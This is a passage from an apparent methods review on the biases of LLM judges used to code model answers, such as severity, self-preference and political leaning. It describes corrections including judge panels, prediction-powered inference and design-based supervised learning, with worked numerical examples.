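The pre-registered essay study by Sunkavalli provides clearer evidence of a bias that judges share and trained people don't. On four sets of English essays, all 11 judges gave lower scores on average than the two trained human raters. Averaged over the four sets, individual judges' scores were 12% to 31% of the score range below the human raters' scores, with a mean of about 19% across judges. The two human raters differed by at most 1%. Averaging the judges' scores would therefore have left most of the gap.

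The judges also differed greatly from one another. On the Brazilian essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the most generous judge scored 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 points below it. All 12 judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations didn't reveal these differences. Scores can also change between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

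Part of the judges' severity may come from the prompt. The human raters had been trained, whereas the judges worked from condensed scoring guides, and paraphrasing the English guide considerably changed the ranking of the judges. In a value study, if judges were equally severe toward every target model, their severity would distort only claims about levels, such as how often a model supports privacy.

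Halo, by contrast, was no stronger in the judges than in the more affected human rater. Sunkavalli's planned analysis found more halo in judges, with an average residual correlation between scores of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for people. But it compared judges scoring Brazilian essays with people scoring English ones. When judges and people scored the same English essays for the same qualities, people showed more halo. On one set, the judges' median was 0.19 and the two people had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges' median was 0.37 and the people had 0.53 and 0.59.

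### Judges that favour related models

Some biases differ between judges and favour particular target models. A panel can then score a model higher simply because one of the judges is a related model.

In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the ranks the other seven judges gave that answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced the bias.

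Judges also prefer answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models and never let a judge assess its own text. The comparison again held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Each family's judge supported that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. The more obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength. It made Qwen look highly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

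Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A judge coding values might similarly treat a familiar way of hedging as more reasonable, but the study measured preferences between answers, not value codes.

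Precise criteria don't remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about whether a text met a requirement. Self-preference appeared even for requirements that a program could check. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, it changed models' scores by up to 10 points and affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy. But the judges differed. GPT-5 wrongly credited its own answers there 1.54 times as often as those of unrelated models, while the two Claude judges showed no self-preference and the two Llama judges judged their own answers more harshly.

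In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of LLM judges' apparent preference for their own answers comes from uncertainty about hard questions. They took cases where a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it wasn't favouring itself. On average, the rate at which judges chose the replacement accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments. About half of the results lost statistical significance, but some bias remained in others. For Gemma 2 9B on one set of general questions, the measured bias fell from 43.5 to 22.9 percentage points.

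The same explanation could account for part of Ansari and colleagues' result, because a judge that lacks the knowledge to answer a medical question correctly may also lack the knowledge to mark down its own wrong answer. Value questions seldom have wrong answers in this sense, so self-preference could be weaker in value coding than in medicine, or take a different form.

Contreras avoided self-preference by not letting any judge rate models from its own developer. This left ten of the 25 models with two judges and the rest with three. If an excluded judge was unusually harsh, its developer's models would have gained an advantage, so the exclusion may have introduced a different bias.

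### Judges' political leanings

An LLM judge could also code answers differently because of its own political or moral leaning. The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns how judges respond to cues or assigned roles rather than how they normally behave.

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated an experiment in which people had coded 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Four models, all since superseded, coded each statement as positive, neutral or negative, both without a party label and with the labels of four parties. Adding the Greens' label raised the chance of a positive code by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the centre-left party's label raised it by 6.7 points. The label of the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points.

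People had shown the same bias for the Greens and the Freedom Party but not for the two centrist parties. It is less clear whether the models' bias was stronger. The Green label raised positive codes by 22 points among people. For the models, the estimate was 13.9 points in one statistical analysis and 45.6 in another that also accounted for differences between statements. The experiment also does not show that the models preferred the Greens. They may have used the label to interpret vague statements, much as a judge might use the name of a target model.

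Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave six LLM judges personas with extreme political views and had them classify content as harmful or harmless. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the personas differed in how readily they labelled content harmful. On a political task, they tended to defend their own side and play down harm in opposing views. Comparing average accuracy alone would have missed these differences. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of how the pull towards socially desirable answers affects LLM coders, also warns against relying on average accuracy.

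An extreme persona probably influences a judge much more than a model's usual leaning does. In *PoliticsBench*, the three judges' scores agreed closely even though their own answers differed, which is close to a null result for ordinary leanings. This is weak evidence that leaning doesn't matter, because there were only three judges and their leanings may not have been far apart. GPT-4.1-mini, which was furthest left, was on the same side of the scale's zero point as Claude.

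A correlation between LLM judges' ratings and people's cannot rule out a bias that only the judges share. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared three people's ratings of the political lean of 100 model answers with those of three LLM judges, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.626. The researchers deliberately chose the condition in which the judges agreed least. But even if the correlation were perfect, every judge could still be placing every answer one point too far to the left.

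### When people and judges disagree

A gap between LLM judges and people doesn't show which of them is wrong. Human coders react to party labels, carry impressions from one score to another and disagree about what they read. In Contreras's study, agreement between people on how responsive individual texts were was only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The raters all lived in English-speaking countries, so they may also have shared expectations about how a helpful answer sounds. If so, the LLM judges could have noticed something that the raters overlooked.

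The right standard depends partly on what a study claims. If the study is about how users perceive a model's answers, the standard should be ratings from a suitable sample of those users, even if the ratings reflect prejudices. If it is about which values a text supports, a majority of people and a panel of LLM judges can both be wrong.

Experiments that change only an irrelevant feature of a text can identify bias without assuming that either human or LLM coders are correct. Adding harmless padding to an answer doesn't change the values it expresses, so a person or model that gives the padded answer a higher value score has made an error. Such experiments can miss a bias that affects both versions of the text equally, like the one that may have placed the balanced answer in *PoliticsBench* left of centre.

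## Ways to reduce or correct coding error

Averaging over shuffled rubric orders cancels much of a judge's position bias, but a judge that codes hedging as opposition will do so in every order. Researchers can deal with errors like this by adding other judges, comparing the judge's codes with human codes, or asking questions whose answers need less coding.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines several judges' codes, usually by average, median or majority vote. It works best against errors that only one judge tends to make, such as Llama 4 Scout's high rate of reversals in *Framing the Narrative*.

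Suppose two target models should both average 3.0 on a five-point scale of support for privacy. One answers plainly and the other hedges. All three judges tend to score the hedged answers 0.4 points too low, and each judge also makes its own errors.

| | Plain model | Hedging model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Judge A | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Judge B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
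| Judge C | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Panel average | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

With Judge A alone, the researcher would find a gap of 0.9 between two models that don't differ. Averaging the judges' scores cancels their individual errors and reduces the gap to 0.4. The remaining gap comes from the error they share, so adding more judges with the same bias would not reduce it. Judges B and C are closer to the true gap of zero than the panel average is, but the researcher would need gold labels to know this.

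Kohli found something similar with nine judges. On three sets of questions about short texts, the majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote on the first set would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when they used the correct answers to weight the judges.

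Choosing dissimilar judges helps more than adding similar ones. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. Three leading judges from different providers reached 93.3% alone.

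A panel's votes on the same item also shouldn't count as separate observations. In 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons on one type of question, a test that counted each of the ten judges' votes separately found a significant difference, but a test with one observation per item did not.

Panels can also help researchers decide which answers people should check. Ba and colleagues devised a risk score that needs no gold labels. It rises when the panel has no clear preference, when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and when reordering the answers or changing the rubric shifts the verdicts. Keeping only the half of the items with the lowest scores cut the error rate by an average of 12.2 percentage points across five benchmarks. The score also flagged some errors where at least 80% of the judges agreed. But it will stay low if every judge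 confidently makes the same mistake under every condition.

### Prediction-powered inference

Correcting an error that all the judges share requires information from outside the panel, usually human codes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (PPI) that combines many automatic codes with a small number of trusted ones.

The judge first codes every answer. The researcher then draws a random sample of the answers and has people code it without seeing the judge's codes. The average difference between the human codes and the judge's codes in this sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the researcher uses to correct the judge's overall average:

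estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human code − judge's code) in the sample.

Suppose a judge codes 2,000 answers from one target model and marks 920 of them (46%) as appealing to privacy. People also code 200 of these answers.

| | Human code: yes | Human code: no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's code: yes | 70 | 24 |
| Judge's code: no | 6 | 100 |

In the sample, the judge labels 94 answers (47%) as appealing to privacy, and people label 76 (38%) that way. The correction is therefore −9 percentage points, and the estimate is 46% − 9% = 37%.

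With N answers in total, n of them coded by people, and V for variance, the standard error is

√(V(human − judge)/n + V(judge)/N) = √(0.142/200 + 0.248/2,000) ≈ 0.029.

This gives a 95% interval of ±5.7 points. The formula assumes that the 200 answers are separate from the 2,000, but here the 200 are among the 2,000. Adjusting for this overlap, as Mozer describes in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026), narrows the interval to ±5.4 points. The next table compares this estimate with the alternatives.

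| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's codes alone | 46.0% | 43.8% to 48.2% |
| Human codes for 200 answers, judge's codes for the other 1,800 | 45.1% | 42.9% to 47.3% |
| Human codes alone | 38.0% | 31.3% to 44.7% |
| PPI | 37.0% | 31.6% to 42.4% |
| PPI with a weight for the judge (PPI++) | 37.3% | 32.3% to 42.3% |

The judge's codes alone give the narrowest interval, but it lies entirely above the corrected estimate. Replacing the judge's codes with human ones where they exist hardly helps, because the other 1,800 codes are still biased. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns about bias in such mixtures. PPI is about as precise here as 310 human codes alone. The gain over the 200 human codes is modest because the judge and the human coders disagreed on 15% of the answers.

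With a worse judge, plain PPI can be less precise than human codes alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the judge's codes a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge's codes. The best weight for an average is the covariance between the human and judge's codes divided by the variance of the judge's codes, which is 0.69 in the example. When people code only a small share of the answers, plain PPI improves on human codes alone only if the best weight is above about 0.5. This follows from a variance formula in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026). The inversion formula from medical screening divides by Youden's J, so it becomes unstable when the judge is poor, whereas PPI++ then relies on the human codes. *Beyond Hard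 Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the judge's probability for every category, not just its top choice, can also affect precision.

The correction is valid only if the human-coded answers are a random sample of the answers under study. Song and colleagues also warn that reusing data that trained the predictor makes the intervals too narrow. Rewording a rubric until the judge matches the 200 human codes would have a similar effect, so researchers should develop the rubric on other answers. They should also use one version of the judge throughout because, as Mozer points out, providers often update their models without notice.

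### A separate correction for each target model and format

When coding error differs between models, applying the same correction to all of them is unsafe. In the earlier example, the plain model and the hedging model each appealed to tradition in 40% of their answers, but the judge found 41% for the plain model and 33% for the hedging one. The correct adjustments are therefore −1 point for the plain model and +7 for the hedging model. If people code the same number of answers from each model and their codes are pooled, the adjustment is +3 for both.

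| | Plain model | Hedging model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's codes | 41% | 33% | 8 points |
| One pooled correction | 44% | 36% | 8 points |
| Separate corrections | 40% | 40% | 0 |

A correction pooled across both models shifts their estimates equally, so the false gap between them remains. Mozer proves that the remaining bias equals the difference between the two groups' average coding errors, and that collecting more human codes doesn't reduce it. Estimating a separate correction for each model removes this bias.

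The same applies when comparing formats. If the hedging model also scores 40% under multiple choice, but the judge scores its free text at 33%, the 7-point gap between formats comes entirely from coding. Human codes for that model's free text would close the gap, while applying the plain model's correction would widen it to 8 points. If an LLM also sorts the multiple-choice replies, people need to check a sample of those too.

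The amount of human coding grows with the number of target models and formats. With ten models and 200 human codes for each, people must code 2,000 answers in one format. If 200 codes were spread over all ten models, each would have only 20, and the interval in the PPI example would widen from ±5.4 points to about ±17.

Correcting each model separately can also fail when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge and separate labels for each model, PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. The order was now right, but the 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7) missed the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but did not bring the estimate much closer to the true lead. Applying the inversion formula separately to each model gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points. In mathematics, where the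 judge was better and the two models were nearly tied, PPI++ put them within a point of each other.

Fiedler recommends weakening the claim when a judge is this unreliable, rather than looking for an estimator that gives a better result. Researchers would know in advance that the judge is unreliable if they calculated the error rates that Zhu recommends reporting for each target model.

### Design-based supervised learning

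Researchers often want to estimate more than an average. For example, they may use a regression to test whether a model's support for privacy depends on the language of the question. Egami, Hinck and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for such analyses in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023).

The researcher decides in advance how likely each answer is to go to a human coder. This probability, π, can vary between answers, but it must be known and above zero. A statistical model then learns to predict the human code from the judge's code and other features, such as the answer's length or topic. The researcher splits the answers into groups and predicts each group using only human codes from the other groups, so an answer's own human code never influences its prediction. Each answer then gets a corrected value:

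corrected value = prediction + (R/π) × (human code − prediction),

where R is 1 if people coded the answer and 0 if they did not. Finally, the researcher uses these values in the average or regression as if they were ordinary codes.

In the privacy example, π is 0.1 for every answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the prediction be the judge's own code. Answers without a human code, and answers on which the judge and the people agreed, keep their values of 0 or 1. The 24 answers that only the judge coded as yes get 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, and the 6 that only people coded as yes get 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. The total is

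896 − (24 × 9) + (6 × 10) = 740,

and 740/2,000 is 37%, the same as with PPI. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) likewise describes the two methods as only slightly different. A value of −9 makes no sense as a code for a single answer, because DSL corrects averages and regressions without repairing individual codes.

Researchers can concentrate human effort on difficult answers by sampling them with a higher probability. For example, people could check a random 30% of the answers that Ba and colleagues' method scores as high-risk, but only a random 5% of the rest. Each human correction then counts 3.3 times in the first group and 20 times in the second, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Checking only the high-risk answers would bias the estimate, because nobody would see the errors that the whole panel makes confidently.

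Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. In one, an LLM classified 500 texts for misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Estimates of the share of misinformation based on its labels alone were off by 9 points, and their 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels added, DSL's intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the LLM was 56.6% accurate, DSL barely improved on the human labels alone (4.9 points compared with 5.0).

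### Repeated verdicts from one judge

Because human codes are expensive, some researchers try to estimate a judge's error rates from its own repeated verdicts. They can do this with a latent class model, which treats the correct code as unknown and infers it from the pattern of verdicts. If a judge codes each answer N times, the simplest version is

number of yes verdicts ~ (1 − θ) × Binomial(N, a) + θ × Binomial(N, s).

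Here θ is the true share of yes answers, a is the probability that the judge wrongly codes a no answer as yes, and s is its sensitivity. This model assumes that repeated verdicts on the same answer are independent given the correct code. But a judge that misses a hedged appeal to privacy will probably miss it again on the next run because the text hasn't changed, and this model would then treat the repeated mistakes as independent evidence.

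Zhang and Martinez proposed a beta-binomial version in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. It gives each answer its own probability of a yes verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is a or s, depending on the correct code. An extra parameter, ρ, measures how strongly verdicts on the same answer correlate. Ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones, by the formula that Kohli applied to panels.

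To test the two versions, Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 verdicts. On the 150 items split about equally between correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats would have been equivalent to about two independent verdicts at most.

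The binomial version's 95% intervals for the rate of false yes verdicts missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. This version also always underestimated the judge's total error. When verdicts correlate strongly, most answers get either zero or ten yes verdicts, and under the binomial model such consistency implies that the judge hardly ever errs. On the balanced items, the beta-binomial intervals contained the correct rate of false yes verdicts about 90% of the time, but they were about 12 times as wide as the binomial intervals.

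The improved version still needs a fairly good judge. Its estimates of the true share were off by an average of 2.7 points when Youden's J was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. It also generally needs at least five verdicts per answer to separate correlation from error. Adding human labels for 10% of the items greatly improved the estimated shares but not the codes of individual answers. Zhang and Martinez recommend PPI or DSL when a researcher wants only an overall rate and has a random sample of gold labels, because those methods rely on fewer assumptions about how the judge errs.

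### Choosing an option after answering freely

A different approach is to let the target model code its own answer. The model first responds in free text without seeing any options, so they can't influence what it writes. The researcher then shows it a list of options and asks which one fits its answer, and a simple parser records the choice.

This design replaces the outside judge with another forced choice, so the number, wording and order of the options again affect the result. In the hurricane shelter example, the target model would have to decide whether its mixed paragraph belonged under point 2 or point 4. Its choice would show how it resolves the conflict when it has to, but a reader might still code the paragraph differently.

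The design also gives every target model a different coder, which can cause differential coding error. If one model favours the first option in a list and another favours the last, two identical paragraphs can get different codes. The judges Xu and colleagues tested differed in this way. Shuffling the options would cancel some of the bias. Researchers could also have each target model choose options for the other models' answers. If two models put the same paragraph in different categories, the difference must come from coding.

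### Counting features of the text

A program can measure features that need no interpretation, such as whether an answer contains the word "privacy", whether it opens with an apology, or how many words it has. It applies the same rule to every target model and gives the same result each time it runs on the same answers.

However, the researcher has to choose the list of words in advance, so the list can leave out what a model would have said, a weakness it shares with fixed options. A model that writes about "being watched" would score zero for privacy, while one that writes "privacy matters less than safety here" would score a point. If target models tend to use different words, the count has differential error, just as a judge's codes can.

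Differences in answer length also complicate comparisons between models. If one model mentions privacy three times in 300 words and another mentions it twice in 100 words, the first has more mentions per answer, but the second has twice as many per 100 words. Both measures are valid, so the researcher should decide before seeing the results which one fits the study's question.

Researchers can also write questions whose answers contain something countable. For instance, they could ask the target model to divide a $100 budget between security cameras and legal aid and explain its decision. The program needs only the two amounts to code the answer. But the researcher has again chosen the alternatives, and the fixed total forces a trade-off that the model might not have made unprompted.

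### Human labels as a convention

PPI and DSL treat human codes as correct, but people also work from a codebook, and some answers fit more than one category. In the earlier euthanasia example, people coded an ambiguous answer as "support" 38% of the time and the judge did so 62% of the time, although both accepted the same labels equally often. Given many such answers, PPI would move the judge's figure from 62% to 38%. This would replace the judge's tendency to code ambiguous answers as "support" with people's tendency to code them as "neither". It wouldn't show that 38% is closer to the target model's true values, or that a single true figure exists.

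Egami and colleagues recognize part of the problem, noting that DSL can be sensitive to inaccurate gold labels. Zhang and Martinez found some human labels in their benchmark hard to settle, although the task was only to compare an answer with a reference. They suggest that future models treat human labels as a second imperfect measurement.

The objection limits what a corrected score means, but an uncorrected score also follows a convention, the convention of one judge using one rubric. The judge may apply this convention differently to each target model, and the convention may change when the provider updates the judge. If human coders use a published codebook, other researchers can examine their convention and try to reproduce it. But if the coders also read one model's polite style as approval, the correction will build their bias into the score.

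If researchers let human coders mark every label that fits an answer, they can correct both the share of answers that could count as support and the share that could count only as support.

Researchers should also repeat the correction with different people's codes, because the confidence interval doesn't account for differences between coders. If a second person coded the same 200 answers in the privacy example and found 62 appeals to privacy instead of 76, the corrected estimate would fall from 37% to 30%. Having both people code more answers would narrow the interval around each estimate, but it wouldn't make the two estimates agree.
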